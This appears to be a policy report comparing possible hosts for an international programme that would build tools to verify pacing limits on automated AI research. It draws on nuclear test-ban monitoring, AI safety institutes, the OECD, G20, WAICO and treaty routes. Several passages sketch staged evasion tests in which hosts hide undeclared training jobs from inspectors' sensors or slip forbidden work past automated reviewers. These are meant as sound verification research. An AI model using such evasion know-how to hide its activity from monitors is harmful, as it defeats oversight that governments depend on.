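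For the last test the Group replaced the four centres with one, in Arlington, Virginia. The full system began operating on 1 January 1995 and was still running when the Group reported in 1996. By then 60 countries had taken part, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996). The primary stations supply data continuously, and the centre requests data from the auxiliary ones when it needs more detail. Scientists from many countries came to work in Arlington, which must have made it easier to trust a centre in the United States.

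Governments negotiated the test-ban treaty between 1994 and 1996, as UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* recounts, and could look at the Group's working system as they did so. Much of that system became part of the treaty's monitoring network. In August 1996, the Group's network already included 32 of the 50 primary seismic stations planned for the treaty and 38 of the 120 auxiliary ones. The auxiliary share was lower because the Group used whatever stations were available, mostly in North America, Europe and Australia, while the treaty needed more even coverage. The prototype centre also handled data from the treaty's other sensors, which pick up the sound of explosions in the sea and the air and sample radioactive particles. It ran until February 2000, and the last of its software reached the permanent centre in Vienna early in 2002. Many of the Group's members went on to work for the new organisation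 or represent their countries there.

Wilton Park's *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* (2018), a report on a meeting of officials and specialists, concludes that technical work is worth pursuing while political progress is stalled. The Group's history broadly supports this. Better seismology made the treaty easier to verify, though it did not bring the treaty into force. Pacing tools may likewise make an agreement easier to verify without bringing it into force.

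### A partnership with no treaty to serve

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a more recent project, works on a problem that resembles AI verification more closely. When a country dismantles a nuclear warhead, inspectors have to confirm that the warhead is real without learning its design. The partnership has been looking for ways to do this since the US State Department and a nonprofit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, launched it in December 2014. By June 2024, its members were 30 countries and the European Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024).

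The IPNDV first met in Washington in March 2015, three months after its launch, according to the European Leadership Network's *IPNDV in the context of the upcoming NPT RevCon*. After nearly three years of study, mostly on paper, its members concluded that several countries together should be able to monitor the dismantling of a warhead and still protect its secrets, according to the NTI. They then held five exercises and demonstrations between March 2018 and December 2019, according to NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report*. France and Germany rehearsed inspections at a German research centre in 2019 and 2022, and Belgium hosted measurement campaigns in 2019 and 2023. The members also invented a nuclear-armed country, Ipinodvia, and worked out how to verify first a limit of 500 warheads and then their complete elimination. This is good evidence that the procedures are workable, but no one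 has yet tested them on a government that is trying to hide something.

One of the partnership's tools, the information barrier, is directly relevant to AI. It measures a secret object and shows inspectors only whether the object passes. The automated reviewer of a company's code that Scher describes would work on the same principle and face the same difficulty, because both sides have to trust a device that neither may open during the inspection. The programme's first recruits should include people who have spent years working on information barriers.

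The absence of China and Russia is a serious weakness of the partnership. Both attended its first phase as observers and did not join the second, Hiroshima for Peace reports. Relations with the West were deteriorating, so the partnership's design may have had little to do with their absence. Still, the US government had announced that it would lead the work, whereas the Group of Scientific Experts had a Swedish chairman and answered to a conference that the two superpowers chaired together. China might well stay out of a US-led pacing programme too.

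The UN has already tried a temporary group of governmental experts on disarmament verification. Before the group started, Wilton Park noted that it would meet only three times in one year, though its work was likely to take decades. Dahlman and Israelsson had made much the same complaint in 1973. Brazil and Norway apparently see the need for something more permanent. In 2024 they were developing a proposal for a UN group of technical experts, with members from countries with and without nuclear weapons, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024).

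### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Seismic waves from a nuclear test cross borders whether or not the testing government agrees. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the United States paid for a large seismic array in Norway, and when researchers compared its recordings with US and Soviet test records after the Cold War, they found that the array had registered every test. Automated AI research produces no similar signal, and most of the evidence of it is in the companies' own files.

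Scientists who hold seismic data also have more reason to share it than AI developers have to share theirs. Most seismic stations record earthquakes, and scientists want to share those recordings for reasons unrelated to bombs. Console reports that the Group's data markedly improved two existing earthquake catalogues. A frontier developer gains nothing comparable by sharing its experiment logs. The Group could also work entirely through governments, while the programme needs companies to cooperate from its first pilot in a real data centre.

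Chips resemble uranium in that few countries can produce either and inspectors can count both. But the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb changes little from decade to decade, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The same chip can also serve ordinary customers and run a forbidden experiment on the same day, so an inspector who has counted every chip correctly still doesn't know whether anyone has broken the rules.

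Earthquakes also made testing easy. The prototype centre in Arlington catalogued 99,212 events without anyone having to set off a bomb. Pacing tools have no such natural source of test cases, so the programme would have to stage violations, for instance by hiding an undeclared training run in a cluster and asking the inspectors to find it. It would also need to plan for cheating from the beginning, or a competent cheat could fool its tools as soon as they were in use. The seismologists were testing whether a complicated system worked when everyone cooperated, and in 1996 they were still recommending that someone evaluate methods for authenticating the data.

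Time is the most serious difference. If the programme started in 2027 and took 20 years, as the Group did, it would finish in 2047, while Gan's full-speed scenario for automated research takes 18 months. The 20 years overstate how long the technical work took, though, because the Group spent much of that time waiting for communications to improve or for governments to want a treaty. It held a workshop in November 1993 to plan the last test and had the full system running 14 months later. Experts can move quickly when they have prototypes and negotiators are waiting for results, which is a good reason to build the AI prototypes before anyone negotiates.

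### What the programme can still copy

The arms-control lesson that applies best to AI is to let rivals do the same analysis separately and compare the results. The American and Soviet centres did this in 1991, and their disagreements showed where the methods were weak. American and Chinese laboratories could each apply a test of research automation to the same published model, or try to work out from power readings what the same cluster had been computing. Neither side would have to trust the other's analysis or reveal a company's secrets.

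The Group's narrow mandate is also worth copying. Governments that disagreed about a test ban could still agree to find out how well they could monitor one. The programme could likewise report how accurately a tool measures something and leave governments to decide what the result means. But it should not take 15 years to get to the problem of telling a forbidden experiment from an ordinary one. That is the main technical problem for AI, and a programme that only collected readings would be of little use.

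The consensus rule is harder to apply to an AI programme. It gave the seismologists' reports authority with every government, but it would let one member delay a tool until the systems it was designed for were obsolete. The programme could require consensus on its mandate but publish technical results without it, even when the laboratories disagree about them.

Whoever eventually verifies an agreement on pacing AI will also need the programme's researchers to keep working after the handover, with funding for that work. The Group of Scientific Experts gave the test-ban organisation in Vienna software, station designs and trained people, and the earthquakes they had to measure did not change afterwards. AI developers will keep changing their methods, so any measurement would need new tests every few months.

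## Using a smaller group of governments

Several governments already employ people in AI safety institutes to write new tests as AI models change, and ten of these bodies have formed an international network. A group this small should be able to share secrets and act quickly. But China does not belong to it, or to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) or the G7, so none of these groups could try out pacing tools on the rival those tools are meant to check.

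### The network of AI safety institutes

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

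The members test models together. In the first exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1, covering its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts about a text it was given. Later rounds tested safeguards in more languages and then AI agents, including whether they would leak sensitive information. The institutes learned at least as much about testing as about the models, because small differences in instructions, settings or scoring could change the results. If governments were measuring automated research, such differences could lead two of them to disagree about whether a model had passed a threshold only because one had given it more time.

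The network's first best-practice guide addresses this problem. It covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, and getting a model to show its full capabilities, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members finished it for their 2026 meeting in Seoul, about 20 months after founding the network. The UN panel's first report took about as long, so a small group isn't necessarily faster. The network will work on agents next, which would bring it closer to measuring automated research, but it has announced no work on counting chips or inspecting company records.

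The network's founding statement is not a treaty. In it, the members call themselves "technical organisations" (Government of Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The network has no legal personality, so it cannot hold money, employ researchers or promise a company confidentiality. Its members have to do these things individually. At the launch, members and private funders announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but this was a total of separate commitments rather than a common budget.

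Governments also share secrets in pairs. In October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier AI risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Britain then agreed to exchange knowledge about advanced systems with Norway, which is outside the network (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). In June, Canada and France announced a General Security of Information Agreement, the type governments use to exchange classified material (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Connecting every pair of the network's ten members would take up to 45 such agreements. Even then, a company that shows an unreleased model to the American institute has not agreed to show it to the other nine.

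The new name leaves out the word "safety", as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) pointed out. The British government attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and Britain had already dropped the word from its own institute's name. The change also suited the American government, whose Commerce Department had renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025 and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

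The United States stayed in the renamed network while attacking the UN's work on AI. It therefore seems willing to agree on how to measure models through the network, as long as nobody treats the measurements as a step towards rules.

### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD, in Paris, has legal personality, a permanent staff and a budget, all of which the network lacks. Most of its 38 members are rich democracies. Its decisions normally require every member's agreement, although a member that abstains doesn't block the others and isn't bound by the result. This veto should appeal to the United States, which could use it to stop any attempt to turn a research programme into a regulator.

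The OECD has already absorbed one AI initiative, the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France proposed and which began in June 2020 with 15 members. The first Trump administration at first stayed out because it feared regulation, but joined just before the launch. Michael Kratsios, who now rejects global governance of AI at the UN, presented the partnership at the time as a way for democracies to counter China. His record suggests that the United States will join an AI body if the other members are friendly countries and the body has no power over companies.

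From the beginning, the OECD supplied the partnership's secretariat, while national centres in Montreal and Paris, and later Tokyo, supported the experts' projects. In July 2024 the partnership's 29 members agreed with the OECD to merge their AI work under the partnership's name. The merger brought in the rest of the OECD's members, for a total of 44 member countries, and gave the partnership a larger policy staff. Governments no longer had to follow two overlapping sets of meetings, and India, Brazil and other countries outside the OECD could take part on equal terms.

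In return, the partnership gave up some independence. Outside experts had sat on its steering committee and developed their own projects, but their work now had to fit the OECD's committees and budget. This was probably a good exchange for a forum that mostly produced reports, but it would be a worse one for the programme. OECD staff are mainly economists and policy analysts, and the organisation has no test clusters or teams of attackers. An OECD programme would have to contract its technical work out to national laboratories, and the committee supervising the engineers would be more used to approving reports.

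China is not a member of the OECD, but that need not exclude it from a programme there, because non-members can join particular activities. China already takes part in the OECD's forum on tax transparency. American support for the OECD has limits, however. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the organisation's global tax deal had no force in the United States, although the country remained an OECD member.

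### The G7 and the G20 as sponsors

The G7 and the G20 can't host a programme because neither has a permanent secretariat. Each passes its presidency to a different government every year, so different civil servants organise each summit. But leaders can use a summit to start a project and then hand it to an organisation that can run it.

The G7 began the Hiroshima process under Japan's presidency in 2023, and it produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD has run a voluntary reporting framework in which companies describe how they manage risks, and it publishes their answers without checking them. G7 officials updated the framework in May 2026, but a month later, at their summit in Évian, the leaders did not mention the process in their texts, as Tanner and colleagues note. France and Japan had reaffirmed their support in April, according to Japan's Ministry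 of Foreign Affairs (2026). The framework can continue without the leaders' attention because OECD staff maintain it between summits. A programme to develop pacing tools would also need staff who could keep it running when its sponsors' interests change.

The Évian summit was more useful for contact with companies. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, and proposed a "trusted partnership" for sharing frontier models. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the Associated Press that the consensus was "we need something", SecurityWeek reports. He had urged the G7 to make sure it produces both the most capable AI and the second most capable. A group with that ambition would have trouble persuading China that its pacing tools are neutral.

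Allies can't rely on American models either. The National also mentions action Trump had taken against Anthropic over a model that finds flaws in software. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution later wrote of an American embargo on the company's latest models. If Washington can stop a company from sharing models with friendly countries, a programme abroad needs more than the company's consent.

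The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a much better sponsor for this purpose. The United States holds the 2026 presidency and chose lighter regulation, energy supply chains and new technology as its themes. Britain takes over at the Miami summit in December and has more ambitious plans. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It would have four parts:

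- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham justified the plan by warning that AI may soon develop with little or no human involvement, a concern the July signatories share. The compact could support their programme by giving independent experts something to check, but none of its four parts mentions speed. The AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before Miami. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the institute told Burnham it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, and that uncertainty is a good reason to pay someone to measure it.

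*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs both the United States and China on board. People familiar with the British discussions are less sure of getting them. According to Politico, as relayed by enikos.gr in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, one suggested something like a coalition of the willing, and another said success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Politico expects Burnham to avoid any substantial move in Miami and to begin private talks instead. The Manchester summit is on 27–28 November 2027, so a programme that waited for the compact would lose a year before it hired anyone. Britain could use that year to start a small pilot and then ask the G20 to endorse it.

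### The Paris call

French President Emmanuel Macron gathered a coalition of this kind on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 50 people joined the discussion, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Representatives of the UN and the OECD also attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

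The list of signatories to the Paris declaration changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both versions listed Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia, and Canada's also listed the Japanese company Sakana AI.

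Several of the commitments overlap with the programme's work. The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including for loss of control, and they see a role in this for the network of institutes. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and keep them in a shared public repository. Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels, which would help with one of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe.

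Developers promised to keep mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This is the promise closest to pacing, but each company decides when to use these mechanisms. The companies' promise to support independent evaluation is also weak, since it applies "where appropriate" and has to be consistent with existing arrangements.

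As Stanciuc notes, the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks means of enforcement. Libnanews (2026) found neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions in the French announcement, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The governments also created no budget or secretariat. On incidents, they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They may not even agree on the text. The version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where results are urgent, while Canada's version omits the word.

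The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. A programme founded on the Paris group would have the support of OpenAI and Anthropic but not of the US government, which can restrict what they share. The programme could begin with open models, and its members could pool their chips to build a test cluster. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends such "compute coalitions", though mainly to make countries less dependent on the United States and China. According to the paper, linking smaller coalitions through the UN will help other countries agree on common methods but will not bind either of the two.

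The Paris group could unintentionally harm the network of institutes. The United States has stayed in the network on the understanding that the network's job is measurement. It might leave if the signatories use the network to carry out a declaration that the United States did not sign, and the network would then lose its most important member.

### One government supplies the secretariat

A coalition with no legal body of its own can work through one of its members. Governments did this for the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risks that they agreed to at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The British institute supplied the secretariat. An independent chair, Yoshua Bengio, led the writers, and about 30 governments, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominated advisers. The advisers could comment, but the writers had the final say. China took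 part. The interim report appeared in May 2024, six months after the summit. The UN panel's first report took much longer.

The same arrangement would suit the programme's early stages. The British state can employ researchers, sign confidentiality agreements and vet staff for access to classified material. Its institute already tests frontier models, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. The latest budget put another £500 million into AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services. Even a modest share of that would exceed the total funding that Baker and colleagues found for verification hardware.

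However, the report reviewed published research, so no government had to trust Britain with a secret. The programme's staff, by contrast, would learn how to defeat devices that may one day monitor Chinese data centres. If they worked for the British state, one of America's closest intelligence partners, China could reasonably refuse to give them anything useful. American support isn't guaranteed either. The United States backed the first full report in 2025 but declined to back the second in 2026. The arrangement also depends on British politics, since a new government could close the secretariat in a single budget.

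Britain, Canada and the United States could probably agree on secure premises and start work within months. The basic difficulty with such a group of allies is that China would have no reason to accept a device that only its members had tried to break.

### A joint US-Chinese working group

The smallest group would be the two countries whose specialists most need to test each other's work. They could use their dialogue on AI to set up a technical working group with a short list of tasks. Each government would pay its own specialists, and the working group would have no power over companies.

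The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar in 1988. They disagreed about how to measure the size of underground nuclear explosions, so each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The explosions took place in Nevada in August and Kazakhstan in September, less than a year after the two governments had agreed on the idea. In 1990 they completed the verification terms for a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of tests.

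In an AI version, each side might set up a cluster of chips in its own country, declare a training run on a published model, and sometimes hide a second job in it. Visitors from the other side would bring their own sensors and try to detect the hidden job. The hosts would then try to fool the sensors, and both sides would record how often they succeeded. The group could also compare tests of research automation, try to slip forbidden work past an automated code reviewer, and agree on what counts as an AI incident. None of this would require access to a company's secrets.

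Much of the programme would remain undone:

- **Company records:** the two governments would probably not share these, so the group could not measure how far a company has automated its research.
- **Chip tracing:** the group would lack the Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch companies' records.
- **Limits on research and decision rules:** Washington would probably keep both off the list of tasks, at least at first.

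The group would also have no legal personality, so if the two sides wanted shared equipment on neutral ground, a third country such as Singapore would have to own it.

Without a separate organisation, the work could stop suddenly. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories cooperated on protecting nuclear material and held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. This ended soon afterwards, when members of the US Congress accused China of stealing American weapons secrets. Since 2011 Congress has also barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios now heads, from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China, with narrow exceptions. The ban doesn't cover CAISI, but Congress could extend it. American specialists might also need an export licence to explain chip security to Chinese colleagues.

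Other governments would have good reasons to object. European and Asian countries might have to install devices in their own data centres that only the United States and China had designed and examined. They might suspect that the two had agreed to leave in a flaw that lets them spy on everyone else. At the November meeting in Paris, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. She is unlikely to welcome an approach that the United States and China have already settled between themselves.

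The two governments could answer some of these objections by publishing their test designs and results and by inviting specialists from other countries to attack the devices before anyone installs them. The network of institutes could organise that review. The Netherlands and South Korea could insist on more than a review in return for sharing their companies' records.

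## Creating a new body, independent or housed by an existing one

A new organisation could own the equipment that a US-Chinese working group would have to leave with a third country, and it could give the Netherlands and South Korea a vote as well as a review. Its founders could also write its mandate for pacing tools instead of adapting one written for atomic energy or telecommunications. However, it would start more slowly, and there is a real chance that it would never do much. A hosted programme avoids some of the delay by using another organisation's legal status, but it has to follow that organisation's rules.

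### Why governments usually create institutions last

Governments facing a new international problem first use the institution that already handles similar ones. If the results disappoint them, they select a different existing institution, then try to change one, and only then create a new one. Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal describe this sequence in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013) and attribute it to officials' limited time and information. Because each further step takes more resources and its results are harder to predict, officials stop at the first institution that seems good enough instead of comparing every possible one to find the best.

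For pacing tools, "use" might mean adding tests of research automation to the US-Chinese dialogue, "select" could mean giving the work to the OECD, and "change" could mean amending the IAEA's Statute. Officials are likely to ask anyone who proposes a new organisation why these smaller steps would fail. A reasonable answer is that the dialogue has no staff, the OECD does not include China and lacks a team of engineers, and more than a hundred governments would have to accept an IAEA amendment.

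Governments tend to follow this sequence, but it may be too slow for pacing AI. When trade officials spend five years on an unsuitable institution, their countries lose some trade. If the sponsors of an AI programme do the same and AI research is automated in that time, the pacing tools will come too late. Sponsors could instead draft a new body's charter while still using the dialogue, and abandon the draft if the dialogue proves enough.

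### One central body or several

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). One of their arguments for a central body is that it has more political weight than a dozen bodies with overlapping tasks. Another is that it saves money and meetings, which matters most to small countries that can't send experts to every forum.

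Cihon, Maas and Kemp argue that a large central body may be slow and hard to reform. The first round of postwar tariff negotiations took months in 1947, while the Uruguay Round, with more than a hundred participants, lasted from 1986 to 1994. A central body also has to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak ones that nearly all do. Having several bodies allows forum shopping, in which a country chooses whichever body will treat it most favourably. This helps countries to escape strict rules, but it also gives them a way round a deadlocked institution. The three conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation if it covers a coherent set of issues, but that locking in a bad design would be worse than having no central body.

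The programme needs less centralisation than AI governance as a whole. Laboratories in several countries can develop sensors separately, and probably should. Acceptance testing does need to be centralised, because a sensor is useful only if both sides believe the same results. Somebody therefore has to run one set of tests and keep one record of how the device failed. A regulator would want as much political weight as possible, but the programme would do better with less because it has to convince Washington that it isn't a regulator.

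Many international organisations stall or close. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray classified about 52% of the international economic organisations in her sample as alive, 10% as dead and 38% as zombies, which still have offices and meetings but make little progress on their mandates. Organisations did better when their staff had some independence from governments and worked in a city where skilled people wanted to live. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found in *Death of International Organizations* (2020) that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815, economic or otherwise, no longer exist.

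Few of these organisations were technical laboratories, so the programme's odds may be different. But its founders should worry most about it becoming a zombie, which continues to exist but achieves little. A new US administration that lost interest could leave the programme in place and simply stop lending it engineers. The programme would also compete for staff with companies that pay far more, so its offices need to be somewhere those staff want to live.

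### The treaty route

Governments can found an organisation by treaty, by a political agreement, or under one country's ordinary law. A treaty has the firmest legal basis and takes the longest:

1. Governments negotiate a founding agreement and sign it.
2. Each signatory ratifies the agreement through its own procedure. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, although presidents have joined some organisations with an ordinary act of Congress or on their own authority.
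3. The agreement enters into force once enough governments have ratified it.
4. The members choose a director, adopt a budget and sign a headquarters agreement with the host country, which usually covers immunities and taxes.

How long a new body takes to set up depends largely on how many ratifications it requires. The treaty on marine life in the high seas, which governments adopted in June 2023, needed 60. It reached that number in September 2025, allowing it to take effect in January 2026, according to AZERTAC's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold*. The International Renewable Energy Agency needed only 25 and took about 18 months, from January 2009 to July 2010. A new body can reasonably be expected to take two to four years to go from serious negotiations to a working office.

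A small group of countries could bring the agreement into force sooner by requiring only three or four ratifications. It could also apply the agreement provisionally, or appoint a preparatory commission to hire people before the agreement takes effect. If the United States is to join, the most useful shortcut would be to avoid obligations that require a Senate vote.

### A political agreement, or a foundation

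A political declaration is not binding and needs no ratification, so governments can agree on one in months. The United States launched Pax Silica this way in December 2025, and seven months later it was offering money from an existing fund under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip-making. But Tanner and colleagues report that several participants in a July 2026 discussion questioned what the partnership had to offer, since it still had no public framework or roadmap.

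The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is a more durable example. The G7 created it at a 1989 summit, and it published its first 40 recommendations the next year. It still has no founding treaty. Its members include both the United States and China. It can't employ anyone in its own name, so the OECD houses its secretariat.

The task force is an encouraging precedent for the programme's membership, but it makes a promise that the programme would be harmless harder to believe. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but when it lists a country as having weak controls, banks elsewhere become wary, and governments often change their laws to get off the list. American officials helped build this system and know it well, so they would not accept that a pacing body must stay harmless because it has no treaty.

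The quickest way to get legal personality is to register a foundation or company under one country's law. The founders choose a country, write the articles, appoint a board, provide initial funding and register. In Switzerland or the Netherlands this can take a few weeks, though tax exemption and a bank account may take longer. Such a foundation could sign a confidentiality agreement with a frontier developer almost immediately.

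A foundation set up to run the programme would be subject to the courts, police and export controls of its home country unless the government granted it immunities. RISC-V International, a nonprofit that maintains an open standard for chip design, moved its registration from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade restrictions. The move helped reassure foreign members, but American members still had to obey American law. American engineers working for a Swiss foundation would have to do the same.

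Governments have also used company law to set up expensive science projects. European XFEL, a German limited company, runs a huge X-ray laser near Hamburg. It is based on an intergovernmental agreement, and its shareholders are research institutions from the partner countries. Russia was the second-largest contributor to the construction, but after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, German research institutions suspended cooperation with Russian ones. A Chinese shareholder in a pacing company would want to know what would happen to its money, devices and data if relations with the host country broke down in the same way.

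A private body can become intergovernmental later, but this may not happen soon. The lighthouse association described in a treaty text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs started in 1957 and became an intergovernmental organisation in 2024. A pacing foundation could do better by writing the conversion into its articles, with a date by which governments must either sign a treaty or decide to continue without one.

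### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has taken the treaty route much faster than usual. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. By November, Xinhua counted 38 founding members.

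China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify it. Russia's government accepted it soon afterwards, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. It is less clear when WAICO came into legal existence. The business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date when both Russia's decree and the agreement took effect. On 3 November, a Chinese planning official said the government was still turning WAICO into a functioning organisation, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported.

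China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not part of the UN, although Guterres attended the signing. According to Klerk.ru's summary, members are to share experience and technology, align their national strategies, and run joint research and education projects.

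Promoting safe and ethical AI systems is one of WAICO's three stated objectives, alongside more international cooperation and wider access to AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that when China first proposed the organisation, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. But after China ratified the agreement, its foreign ministry said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in the global South. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi has promised 5,000 training places over five years. None of these accounts mentions measuring automated research or inspecting data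 centres.

Members are still trying to shape the organisation. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said some members liked the idea (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). Another member could propose a department for verification. The joint research task might be broad enough to cover verification without an amendment to the agreement.

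A verification department at WAICO would still lack the companies and governments whose cooperation matters most. No Western country had signed by July. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise described WAICO as more about optics than clear commitments. They also said few African countries had joined, although Reuters counted ten. Before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, wrote that his country would welcome American membership, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which relays the South China Morning Post. But the White House rejects global governance of AI and is unlikely to join an organisation based in Shanghai, especially one that many see as a rival to Pax Silica.

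WAICO's membership could broaden. In 2015, Britain, Germany and other US allies joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, another organisation that China had proposed, despite US disapproval. But the bank may be a weak precedent, because a development bank offers construction contracts and a share in lending decisions, while a host for pacing tools would ask developers for their secrets.

China offered training and technology and asked for few commitments in return, so the speed of the signing is a poor guide to how quickly countries would agree to the programme. Negotiating access to chips, code and experiment logs would take much longer. WAICO could still be useful later by training officials from its member countries, some of which may be hosting data centres by then, to use the finished tools.

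### Designs for a purpose-built body

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions, two of which bear directly on the choice of host. One is an International AI Agency, which would promote research, share the benefits of AI, set safeguards and check that countries comply. Belfield proposes building it in five phases: running the first joint tests of frontier models, developing the network of safety institutes, agreeing on safeguards at AI summits, beginning to monitor compliance, and trying out audits and inspections of data centres.

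Countries would have a strong reason to submit, because a separate agreement would allow advanced chips to be exported only to states whose regulation the agency had certified. Belfield thinks this is feasible because the supply chain is concentrated. Each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

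The first two phases have largely happened, since the network exists and its members test models together. American support ends at the next phase, which requires governments to agree on safeguards. China has its own objection. It doesn't belong to the network, so an agency that grew out of the network and controlled China's access to chips would look like an international version of the existing export controls. Belfield also assumes that AI progress will continue to depend mainly on computing power, and concedes that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case. Scher's evidence on small experiments suggests that much of the important research already needs very few chips, so the agency's main incentive, access to chips, may not influence the developers who most need watching.

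Belfield's other institution is a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies to train frontier models together. It would start with a pilot project, invest more if the pilot succeeded, and gradually absorb competing projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. That order may suit a project meant to stay ahead, but not one to develop pacing tools, which China has to help test. The partnership could still make checking easier, because a few well-guarded sites are simpler to monitor than several companies' data centres on different continents.

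*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition with an Executive Council whose first members would be two rivals, the United States and China. The council could later admit other states with leverage over AI, but it would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and its authorities would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

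The technical body under this council would trace existing chips, follow new ones from the factory and develop tamper-resistant ways to monitor their use. Until those methods worked, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt this plan soon, and they admit that it would give up the American lead, expose some sensitive information and impose costs on industry.

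Much of this could be useful to a body with no power to ban anything. A two-country council with room for more members matches what the United States and China have been willing to do so far. The draft also supports each country's independent efforts to check the other, so the technical body would not need to be the only one doing verification. But the programme can't copy the council's authority over training, because that would make it the kind of body the United States has said it will refuse.

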